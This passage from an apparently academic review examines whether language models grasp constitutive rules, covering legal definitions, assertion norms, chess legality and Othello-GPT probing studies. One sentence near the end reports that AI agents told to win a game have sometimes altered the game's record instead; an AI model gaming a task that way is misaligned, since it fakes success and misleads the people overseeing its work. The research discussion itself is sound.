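Brinck's criticism suggests testing whether a model can tell a void act from a forbidden one, and this is probably the most informative test. The model must say whether failing to follow a rule makes the act void, leads to a sanction, or both. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which describes a formal language for norms called eFLINT, separates permission to do something from the institutional power to do it. A manager whose boss has told her to stop buying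 paper lacks permission to order more, but she may still have the power to bind the firm by signing an order. A passer-by who signs the same order has no such power, even if nobody ever forbade it. Lawyers need even finer distinctions, and *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, includes errors about them. These include calling a void contract voidable, which means that somebody may cancel it, and switching between "not yet formed" and "void" for the same contract within one answer.

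A further test concerns standing, the position that gives a person's words the power to change a status. A referee can send a player off, but a spectator who shouts the same words cannot. Children aged four to seven have some sense of this. In *Children's Awareness of Authority to Change Rules in Various Social Contexts*, Zhao and Kushnir showed them videos of other children playing. The viewers thought that a child playing alone could change the rule of the game, but for a group their answers depended on who had started the rule. Standing often depends on a constitutive rule of its own, such as a rule for joining a group. *Groups as institutions*, a set of four experiments with 229 children aged four to nine, found that young children can reason about such rules.

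*Blind Refusal* (2026) examines when language models refuse to help people get around rules. Some of its cases are useful for studying standing because the rule comes from a body that has overstepped its jurisdiction or a delegate who has exceeded their mandate. But a model that refuses may think the rule is valid, or it may see that the rule is void and refuse out of caution. To test its grasp of standing, researchers would need to ask it directly whether the rule binds anyone.

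Once an act has succeeded, the model's later answers should reflect how it changed everyone's rights and duties. For example, signing a purchase agreement creates a duty to pay only if the signature is valid. A model can correctly explain that a contract is void and then remind the buyer when payment is due. This would suggest that it had only learned to apply the word "void" to defective contracts.

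Finally, the model should be able to do all of this for an invented practice, which it cannot have read about. *Reading the Room* (2026) takes this approach to norms in general. It uses 48 "silly norms" that are unlikely to appear in training text, so a model that follows them must have learned them during the experiment. But at least some of these norms are regulative. One of its examples is to write more than 400 words, and a 300-word message breaks this norm but is still a message. To test constitutive rules, researchers would have to invent statuses as well as requirements.

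### An illustration: the token and the well

Suppose two invented villages each have one well and one clay token. Every day one villager has "first water", which means she draws water before everyone else and must coil the rope afterwards. The villages differ in what their rule about the evening bell does.

- In the village with a ban, whoever is holding the token at sunrise has first water that day. Only the person with first water may hand the token over, and nobody may do so after the evening bell.
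- In the village with a validity rule, first water goes each sunrise to whoever received the token in the latest valid pass. Handing it over is a valid pass only if the giver has first water and the evening bell has not yet rung.

On Monday Ada has first water. After the evening bell she hands the token to Ben, who keeps it overnight. At noon on Tuesday Ben hands it to Cleo.

| Test | Question | Village with a ban | Village with a validity rule |
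|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | What did Ada do on Monday evening? | She handed over the token when she was not allowed to | She handed over the token but did not make a valid pass |
| Context | What if she had done it at noon? | She would have done nothing wrong | Ben would have had first water on Tuesday |
| Void or forbidden | Did Ada break a rule? | Yes | No |
| Standing | Can Ben give Cleo first water for Wednesday? | Yes | No |
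| Updating | Who must coil the rope on Tuesday? | Ben | Ada |

The sixth test is the setting itself, because both villages are invented. Both have a status, first water, so that there is something to compare on Tuesday morning. Handing over a piece of clay is an ordinary act in both. The villages differ only in the function of the rule about handing it over. Hindriks and Guala could reword the validity rule as a regulative one, but Ada would still have first water on Tuesday.

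A model that grasped only regulative rules would treat every rule as a do or a don't, so it would give the answers for the ban in both villages. It would say that Ada broke the rule and that Ben, who has the token, draws water first. A model could also make the opposite error and assume that any breach cancels the act. It would then wrongly say that Ada still draws first in the village with the ban. Either model would get half of these questions right if researchers marked each answer separately, but none if credit required answering the same question correctly for both villages.

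Many natural questions would not distinguish between the two kinds of grasp. If researchers asked whether something went wrong on Monday evening, a model could reasonably say yes for both villages. If they asked when Ada should have handed over the token to give Ben first water properly, the answer would be "before the bell" for both.

No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of rule in language models on matched items like these. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a similar subject but does not make a matched comparison. It reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote a fixed classification into a legal rule where a constitutive norm belonged. The study with Max and Henri gave children both game rules and moral rules, and 11 of 16 children protested whichever puppet broke a moral rule.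 But breaking a game rule meant moving a block in a different way, while breaking a moral rule meant destroying something the adult had made, such as a balloon with a flower drawn on it, so the children may have been reacting to the damage rather than the kind of rule.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a well-matched pair of stories can mislead, most obviously because a model may repeat a memorised answer. Its training data include many explanations of checkmate and of wills without witnesses. Setting the story in an invented village helps, but the story still resembles familiar ones about missed deadlines. Researchers could therefore reverse the condition in some items, so that a pass is valid only *after* the bell. A model that relied on the usual pattern would get those items wrong.

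A model that waits until morning to hand over the token may also simply be obeying the prompt, if the prompt says not to hand it over after the bell. The daxing experiments have a similar weakness, because an adult taught the rule. When Brandl and colleagues repeated them, many children looked to the adult first and stepped in only when the adult ignored them. To avoid this problem, researchers could leave the rule out of the prompt and give the model a record of past evenings. In the village with the ban, neighbours scold anyone who hands over the token late, and the person who received it draws water first the next morning. In the village with the validity rule, nobody scolds, and the previous holder still draws first. The model would have to work out from this record what happens on Tuesday.

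Imitation could still produce some correct behaviour. A model shown ten villagers handing over the token at noon might do the same in either village without grasping the rule. For the same reason, Rakoczy and colleagues did not accept copying as evidence that children understand a game. The record should therefore leave out some of the cases the questions ask about, such as a handover by someone who has the token but not first water.

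A model may also forget who has the token or whether the bell has rung, and so fail for reasons unrelated to constitutive rules. A control question can catch this, such as who is holding the token at sunrise on Tuesday. The answer is Ben in both villages, and if a model gets this wrong, its other answers are not evidence of how it understands passes. Brandl and colleagues used the same kind of check with the traffic light. They asked the children about the rule and the colour of the light, and at least 95% answered each question correctly on the first try, so ignorance of either does not explain the children's silence at the red light.

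Ruling out these explanations one at a time does not prove that the six tests measure a single ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) suggests checking whether scores correlate with other measures as a theory predicts. Here, models that can tell void acts from forbidden ones should also tend to update duties correctly. If the two scores were unrelated, or only reflected how well a model keeps track of long stories, it would be hard to justify calling them a measure of constitutive understanding.

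### What a model represents, answers and does

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) point out in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* that a toddler may move a pawn one square forward without following any rule of chess. Interviews reveal what a child judges right or wrong, but they do not directly show whether the child feels bound by the rule. Measures such as how long an infant looks at an event can't separate what the infant expects people to do from what it thinks they ought to do.

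Researchers can study what a language model represents internally, what it answers and what it does as an agent. Suppose a model keeps the rota for the village with the validity rule. It correctly answers that Ada has first water on Tuesday. It may still enter Ben's name on the rota, perhaps because, according to the latest message, he has the token. Another model may enter Ada's name only because the software rejects any change after the bell. That entry would be right, but the model might not be able to explain why.

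Researchers may be able to read from a model's internal activity whether the bell had rung, or even whether the pass was valid. This would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they would also need to change that activity and see whether the answer or the rota entry changes with it.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, recommend looking for norms in behaviour before investigating the mechanism. They argue that models produce behaviour very differently from people, so a search for human-like psychology could miss norms that work in some other way. They are writing about norms that groups of agents maintain among themselves, but the same order makes sense here, because an account of a model's internals has little to explain until the model gives different answers for the two villages.

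A model that answers correctly but acts wrongly may still have the concept. Brinck adopts a distinction from the philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin between knowing a rule, believing that it is in force and being moved by it. The model that put Ben on the rota may know what makes a pass valid but wrongly believe that the village has dropped the rule. It may also know that the rule is in force but fail to apply it while editing. Researchers could tell these two cases apart by asking the model, just before it edits the rota, whether the rule still holds and whose name should go in.

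## Can models say what counts as what?

The easiest way to find out what a model knows about social rules is to ask it. Researchers have asked models about everyday behaviour, law and speech acts, and the models usually answer well. But few of these researchers tried to distinguish constitutive rules from regulative ones, so a high score may reflect knowledge of either kind.

### Whispering, whistling and reading in church

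Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

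GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average by 0.68 points, less than those of any of the 555 participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates. After rounding, GPT-4.5 beat 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own views. A participant who can't stand dogs on buses is scored as less accurate for saying so. Strimling and colleagues argue that these personal ratings are mostly estimates of a shared standard, but they accept that a future study should also ask people to predict the average.

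The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church at about 6.4, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it even lower. All four models rated mumbling at the movies two to three points lower than people did. The researchers suggest that the models took "reading" to mean reading privately during a service, whereas people thought of hymns and scripture. Similarly, mumbling is considerate when talking in a cinema, though it is usually rude elsewhere.

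These ratings measure how appropriate an act is, not what makes it count as that act. People can run, eat or whistle in church whether or not a rule forbids it, so such a rule is regulative. One of the 37 behaviours, playing cards, does depend on constitutive rules, but a model can tell that it is inappropriate in class without knowing what wins a hand. Reading in church may be an exception. Perhaps the models misjudged how appropriate it was because they failed to recognise that reading from a hymn book counts as taking part in the service, but this is a guess that the ratings can't confirm.

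### Definitions in law

Law is a better place to look, because legal definitions are counts-as rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example that taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it. Likewise, a tax statute may count a person with a certain age, home and source of support (X) as a dependent (Y) for the purposes of that statute (C). Other sections use the word "dependent" to settle who owes what, but the definition itself imposes no duty. Another statute may define the same word differently.

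In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, James Wiles keeps definitions and duties apart by storing them in separate lists. For example, one constitutive rule turns the fact that somebody is 18 into the status of adult, and a rule in the list of obligations makes adults pay taxes. In January 2024 he asked GPT-4 to translate four English statements into code of this kind. One was "Every man is obliged to run", for which GPT-4 wrote this rule:

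```
legalRule[person_] := man[person] -> mustRun[person]
```

Given the name James, the code labels James a man and attaches a duty to run. It doesn't check any fact about him, so it would label Mary a man too. Wiles explains that the rule about who counts as a man belongs in the constitutive list and the duty to run belongs among the obligations. In the style of his other examples, the correct version would look like this:

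```
constitutiveRules = {"adultMale" -> "isMan"}
obligationRules   = {"isMan" -> "mustRun"}
```

If lawmakers later change who counts as a man, they need to edit only the first line. The word "owner" makes a property code easier to amend in the same way. GPT-4's version lacks this advantage.

On its own this mistake is weak evidence, since the English sentence doesn't define "man" and GPT-4 did get the duty right. Another of the four statements, that when a manager is obliged to do something, his secretary is obliged to write it in his agenda, is more revealing. GPT-4 wrote a function for being a manager but never used it, so the secretary had to write down any listed task, whoever it belonged to. In a comment on one of its own tests, GPT-4 correctly wrote that there should be no obligation because Dave was not a manager. The code imposed one anyway, and Wiles didn't notice until he was preparing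 the paper. This was a single session with a model that is now long out of date, so it doesn't show how often current models make such errors.

Larger tests give the model a statute and ask it to decide cases. One of the best known is SARA, which *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes as nine sections of the US federal tax code, moderately edited to make them self-contained and unambiguous. The prompt includes the statute, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on SARA in *Reasoners or Translators?*. In 172 of the cases, the model does no arithmetic and only decides whether a statement involving a concept such as "dependent" follows from the facts and the statute. The models got between 83% and 92% of these right, where guessing would get about half. The range was the same when the researchers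 reworded the cases without changing their meaning.

German law students learn to apply definitions in writing, in four steps. They state the rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts of the case, and give the result. In the third step, called *Subsumtion*, they decide whether X counts as Y. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) gave 12 systems 581 published exam cases, 15 new ones they wrote themselves, and 531 short questions about legal principles. The table shows five of the systems.

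| System | Published cases passed | New cases passed | Correct yes/no decisions on short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 73% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30% | 47% | 69% |

A pass needs only 4 points out of 18, on a scale so severe that about 30% of candidates fail the first state examination. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.76 with those of human graders. The total also includes marks for structure and terminology, so a pass doesn't prove that the system carried out the third step well. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can hide the lack of that step. Expert graders also differ widely among themselves. In a German study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, and the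 highest and lowest grades for each answer were on average 6.47 points apart.

### When a contract redefines a word

Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. The model answered wrongly when it was given only the reporting clause and correctly when it was also given the definition.

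The newest models nearly always follow a new definition if the prompt states it. On 1,244 questions that redefined a word, GPT-6-astra used the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Real contracts are harder. On 1,500 questions about them, adding the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%, because adding it corrected 163 of 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones.

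Some of the remaining errors may come from the test rather than the model. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit. Language models also drafted the contract questions and the answer key. When two models checked 20 of these questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. The contract results are therefore weaker evidence about the model than the results on the 1,244 simpler questions, which people wrote.

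When a statute leaves a word undefined, judges may ask what it ordinarily means. Some legal scholars have proposed consulting language models for this, because the models have learned from so much ordinary English. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested the idea with questions that offered two possible answers, and found the models neither accurate nor consistent enough. Applying a stated counts-as rule may therefore be a separate skill from working out what an unstated one covers, although the studies used different models and questions.

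### The rule for asserting

Speech acts are closer to Searle's own examples. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert something only if one knows it. García-Carpintero sets out the arguments for this in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*. People challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", which would be an odd response to a guess. The rule also explains why someone who hasn't seen the result of a large lottery shouldn't flatly tell a ticket-holder "Your ticket did not win", even though this is almost certainly true. Other philosophers prefer a weaker rule, requiring only that the statement be true or only that the speaker have reasonable grounds for believing it.

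Frank Hindriks objects that such rules may be merely regulative. Asserting something may just mean giving the hearer a reason to think that one believes it, and the rules may come from the ordinary moral duty to be sincere. García-Carpintero replies that this duty can disappear when somebody has an excellent reason to lie, yet the liar still seems to be breaking a rule. He compares this with breaking a promise for a good reason. He admits that his point depends on intuitions that not everyone shares.

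On Williamson's account, a person who asserts something without knowing it still asserts it, but improperly. Williamson's rule is therefore constitutive in the sense García-Carpintero defends for games, where a rule can define a practice and still be broken. A model could grasp this rule completely without showing that it can recognise when an act is void.

Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, is a convenient test for such a rule. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, because it often rains without a given person knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as having the belief that the second half denies.

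In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested 12 models with 200 sentences of this form. Eleven were open-weight models with 4 to 36 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers asked each model to imagine that someone had sincerely said the sentence and say whether it made sense. They asked the same about harmless sentences ("…but that's okay") and contradictions ("…but it isn't"). Like people, nearly all the models accepted the paradoxical sentences less often than the harmless ones and more often than the contradictions. Rephrasing the paradoxical sentences didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

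The researchers then tested the same words in a different act. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from her worksheet aloud and add a comment, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Reading a line aloud doesn't count as asserting it, so the sentence should no longer sound odd. With their reasoning mode on, the models accepted it 53 percentage points more often than when Robin asserted it, compared with an increase of only 6 points for harmless sentences. This is good evidence that the models distinguish between cases where the same words count as different acts.

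A harder test examined whether the models understood *why* the sentence is odd. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what Robin's evidence showed, what she believed and what she was doing. Each model answered from two sides:

- **As speaker:** in a given situation, how likely is Robin to say each of four things? These were that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, and the paradoxical sentence.
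- **As hearer:** given what Robin said, how likely is it that she was in each situation?

As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly followed the norm "assert only what you believe". Suppose Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe, but her fear makes her believe it isn't. These models expected her to say that it isn't safe. Under the rival norm, "assert only what you have proper justification for", she could say that it is safe and even add that she doesn't believe it. The K2 models agreed about equally with both norms when they used reasoning. The researchers did not test Williamson's knowledge rule, so their results don't show whether the models follow it.

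The models' answers as speakers and as hearers often conflicted. As speakers, Claude Haiku 5.5, the Gemma models and all but the smallest Qwen model ruled out the paradoxical sentence in the skywalk case. As hearers, they judged that somebody who said it might well be in that situation. Reasoning made the mismatch worse. With reasoning on, the models in each family accepted, as hearers, between 27% and 58% of the situations in which they had answered that Robin would not utter the sentence, compared with between 2% and 34% without reasoning.

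A hearer has to explain a strange remark somehow, and may reasonably allow that other people follow looser norms. But in some of the 12 situations Robin was reading aloud, teasing a friend or misspeaking, so the models had other explanations available. Zheng and colleagues report no human results for the speaker and hearer questions, and people might be inconsistent too. Still, if a model derived its judgment from a rule about what speakers may assert, its answers to the two kinds of question should match better than they do.

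### Telling a promise from a menu

Recognising which act somebody has performed is a simpler task. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 items in pairs, with the same sentence performing a different act in each of two contexts. For example, a mother says that tomorrow's dinner is beef. She is giving information if her daughter has asked what they are having, but making a promise if her daughter has said that she would like beef.

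The best of 12 models, Claude 3 Opus, got 71.94% right when it could choose from a list and 65% when it had to answer in its own words. None matched people, and most did much worse when the act was indirect. These models are now several generations old, but the more recent *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit in smaller models. They usually recognised the broad purpose of a remark, such as asking a question, but often chose the wrong specific label within that group.

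Each Korean pair keeps X the same and changes C, so it is a fair test of whether a model takes context into account. But a model could label the mother's remark a promise without being able to infer that she now owes her daughter beef. Whether a model can make assertions or promises of its own is a separate question.

### Knowledge or exposure

A correct classification is evidence that a model has learned something about the practice. But training data includes a lot of text about theft, dependents and promises, so the model may only be reproducing the label that usually goes with such facts.

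Kordjamshidi and colleagues tried to measure how much of SARA itself the models had seen. They showed each model the original wording of a case among reworded versions and asked it to pick the original. After correcting for guessing and for bias towards certain positions in the list, they estimated that Gemini 3 Pro recognised at least 90% of the material and GPT-4o about 25%. Models that recognised more also tended to score higher on the tax questions, but this doesn't prove that memory caused the higher scores, since the newer models may be better at both.

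Changing the law is a more direct check. On 100 arithmetic cases, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% with the original statute, 84% after the researchers changed the figures in the statute, and 75% after they also changed the figures in the cases. The second drop may be partly due to harder questions, because the false answers in the altered cases were only about 1% to 5% away from the correct tax. When the same model only translated each case into a formal language and an ordinary program applied the rules, the score stayed between 96% and 98%. The model could evidently describe the facts, but was less reliable at applying rules that differed from the ones it had probably seen.

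However, the researchers changed only the numbers and dates in the rules. In the cases about concepts, they changed the wording but not the rules, so the test doesn't show whether a model would follow a new definition of "dependent" through to all its consequences.

Wu and Xiao's results suggest that prior exposure to a word can mislead a model. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked questions without supplying the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% wrong when a term was a common word with a new meaning, but only 12.7% wrong when the term was made up. It apparently fell back on the familiar meaning of the common words. Across all these questions, an explanation based on the source cut its errors from 18.2% to 1.8%, so a stated rule can usually override a familiar meaning.

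The models' written reasoning about Moore's paradox also suggests that they rely on remembered knowledge. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. When the sentence came without any context, 70% of the models' chains of reasoning used a rule about the paradox or about sincere assertion to reach the answer "No". In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 based its answer on the rule about half the time, and so rejected a sentence that the context made acceptable. Zheng and colleagues note that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the mismatch between the speaker and hearer answers.

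Knowledge learned from text can be real knowledge. A law student who learns from a textbook who counts as a dependent can apply the rule to a client the textbook never mentioned. New cases test this ability, so the 15 new German cases are better evidence than the published ones, although they were also somewhat easier than the hardest exams. Questions that also introduce a new definition are better still, and the strongest models do well on them when given the definition. But a redefined word need not give anybody a right or a duty, so a model can apply it perfectly and still pass only the test of naming.

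## Do models represent the rules of games and invented practices?

Games are the simplest place to look for a grasp of constitutive rules, because their rules are complete and written down, and a program can check every move. In chess, moving a bishop straight forward doesn't count as a move, and the player normally has to take it back. Giving away the queen for nothing is a legal move, though a terrible one. How often a model makes illegal moves is therefore a separate question from how well it plays.

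### Chess on strange boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested whether models keep to the rules when a position looks unlike anything in their training data. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
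- Shuffled positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the normal set-up. The researchers dropped any that appeared in the database.
- Scattered positions came from putting both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The researchers kept only boards that passed basic checks, such as having no pawns where pawns cannot be.

Each model received the whole board as a line of text and had to recommend the best move. GPT-5 ran at two reasoning settings, and the other models ran at their lowest. The table shows how often the recommended move was illegal.

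| Model | Familiar | Shuffled | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and end square, and the others are for ordinary chess notation. Claude's last figure is probably too high, because a length limit cut off 200 of its 500 answers on scattered boards. Of the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built only for chess, made no illegal moves.

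The study also scored the quality of each move, with a penalty of 1,000 points for any illegal move. On one scattered board, White's king was in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 answered the check with a legal knight capture that lost the game, for a penalty of 992. With minimal reasoning, it chose a different knight capture that left the king in check, for a penalty of 1,000. The penalties are almost the same even though only the first capture counts as a move in chess, so the rate of illegal moves is better evidence about constitutive rules than the quality score.

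Pleiss and his colleagues argue that a player who has really learned the rules should keep to them on any board. A strange position can make a good move harder to find, so the player might need more time, but a bishop still moves in the same way. They cite an experiment in which expert and novice players looked for double checks and made errors less than 1% of the time, whether the board showed the usual chess symbols or unfamiliar letters. However, nobody has tested people on the scattered boards, and a person who had to read them from a line of text would probably make some mistakes too.

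Much of the failure involves check. A player in check must deal with it at once, which rules out many otherwise legal moves. The side to move was in check on 54% of the scattered boards but only 3.4% of the shuffled ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Even without check, GPT-4o moved illegally more often on scattered boards (51.7%) than on shuffled ones (32.7%). But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning moved illegally on only 0.9% of scattered boards without check, compared with 21.9% of those with it. Its illegal moves came mostly from failing to notice a check or find a legal reply, and very few came from the unfamiliar board alone.

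Newer models do better, at least on less extreme boards. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) took positions from online chess puzzles and played 14 random legal moves from each. On 50 questions about legal moves, GPT-5.5 made no errors with reasoning but got 26% wrong without it. Claude Opus 4.6 got 6% wrong with reasoning and 20% without. These boards resemble the shuffled positions more than the scattered ones, so the perfect score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would follow the rules in every position. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but there don't seem to be comparable results for them yet.

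### A wrong rule or a wrong board?

A model could know how every piece moves and still move illegally because it is wrong about where the pieces are, just as it could fail the questions about the well because it forgot who had the token. On the board where White was in check, GPT-4o recommended moving the pawn on b7 sideways to g7, which pawns can't do. The move alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o mistook the pawn for a piece that can move sideways, such as a rook or queen, or failed to apply the rule for pawns.

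The prompt in this study contained the whole board, so the models didn't have to remember earlier moves. But they did have to decode notation in which "3k4" means three empty squares, a black king and four more empty squares. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that models may split such unusual lines into fragments they have rarely seen. Misreading the board therefore remains a possible explanation.

Liu and colleagues found that a model can do well on one kind of chess question and badly on another. With reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini got 7.3% of questions about a visible board wrong, 75% of questions about a hidden board it had to follow from a list of moves, and 36% of questions about legal moves. Claude Opus 4.6, also with reasoning, got 22.7%, 2.1% and 6% wrong, respectively. These figures don't separate knowledge of the rules from knowledge of the board, because even the visible-board questions,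 such as whether one piece could capture another, required knowing how the pieces move as well as where they are.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes more suitable questions. Its tasks include listing the pieces on the board, giving the legal moves of a particular piece, and giving the board that results from a series of moves. Separate averages for these tasks would still not show why a model makes illegal moves. Researchers need to ask for the pieces and for a move on the *same* board, then count illegal moves only where the model listed every piece correctly. Illegal moves would almost disappear if the model's problem was misreading the board, but would persist if it was failing to apply the rules. Nobody appears to have published this result for scattered boards.

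Giving a model a list of legal moves doesn't show whether it represents the rules either, because it can choose a legal move from the list without knowing the rules or the board. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small model trained for chess moved illegally 0.2% of the time with such a list and 30.7% of the time without it. *LLM CHESS* (2025) also describes models choosing a move that wasn't on the list they were given, which shows only that they didn't use the information they had.

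The distinction between tracking the board and representing the rules is also not entirely sharp. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can follow a game from its moves, counts castling rights as part of the game's state. A player who moves her king and then moves it back has the same pieces on the same squares, but she has lost the right to castle. The rules create that right, so a model that overlooks its loss has missed an institutional fact as well as a past move. Tracking who still owes what after a promise presents a similar difficulty.

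### How a probe reads a board

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of the board and the rules. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move from lists of moves in randomly played legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model learned to choose legal moves more than 99% of the time.

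To test whether such a network keeps track of the board, researchers use a probe, a small program trained separately from the network. They run many games through the trained network and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally after each move. They train the probe to predict from these numbers what is on one square, such as D4. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain information about D4. Repeating this for all 64 squares gives a prediction of the whole board.

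Li's team found that simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. More complex probes reduced the error to as little as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a complex probe might compute the board state itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this worry by labeling each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether it was black or white. Linear probes then got more than 99% of squares right.

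A probe can also succeed by using information that is obvious from the list of moves. In Othello, a square stays occupied once someone plays on it, so the list shows which squares are occupied. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a "floor", the score achievable from simple features of the input alone. A probe that recovers the colour of Othello discs is therefore better evidence than one that recovers only which squares are occupied.

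Li's and Nanda's teams both tested whether the network uses the board that a probe finds. They changed the activations so that the probe would read a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly by using an internal board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board. Singh and colleagues looked for individual neurons that responded to simple conditions, such as a certain diagonal making a move legal. In one layer, short lists of conditions described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. When they switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, the predicted probability of the matching move fell about twice as much when that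 pattern made the move legal as when a different pattern did.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) also trained probes on illegal moves. The probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and told apart three kinds of mistake: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing the activations would make Othello-GPT play illegally.

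The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small chess networks and provoked every one into an illegal move by playing it against programs that chose legal moves for that purpose. A network trained on 10 million random games moved illegally in 97% of games against the most effective opponent, and in 67% against an opponent that played random legal moves. In most of the networks, the board that a probe recovered had no causal effect on the predicted move, so recovering a board does not show that the network uses it.

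### What legal games leave out

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game, because its activations represent the board and it connects each move to a change in that board. This reasonably describes how Othello-GPT follows a game, but a model can represent which moves are legal without representing that the rules make the game what it is.

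Two versions of Othello could treat a disc on the wrong square differently. In one, the disc doesn't count and the player has to take it back. In the other, the disc stays on the board, but the player pays a fine. If nobody ever plays on a wrong square, both versions produce the same game records. Othello-GPT learned only from legal games, so it couldn't learn which version they came from. A probe that detects "legal" moves may only be detecting the kind of moves that occur in those games.

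Balogh and Jelasity point out a further problem with networks trained on good chess games. Strong players avoid terrible moves as well as illegal ones, so training a network to predict their moves does little to make it distinguish the two. Training on random games helps, because random players make plenty of terrible moves, but it still doesn't show what happens when somebody breaks a rule. The training data would have to include illegal moves and their consequences, such as a player having to take back a disc or pay a fine.

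Large language models are trained on text about such consequences and about winning, which are absent from the move lists used to train Othello-GPT. Yet AI agents told to win a game have sometimes altered the game's record instead, which doesn't count as winning.

One way to test whether a model knows what counts as chess is to show it an impossible position. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several models on a position with a white pawn on g1, which no legal game can produce because white pawns start on the second row and only move forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position for that reason. DeepSeek Chat declared that White was certain to win, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also gave numerical evaluations. So did Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which suggests that a program can play very well without recognizing illegal positions.

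### Games with changed rules

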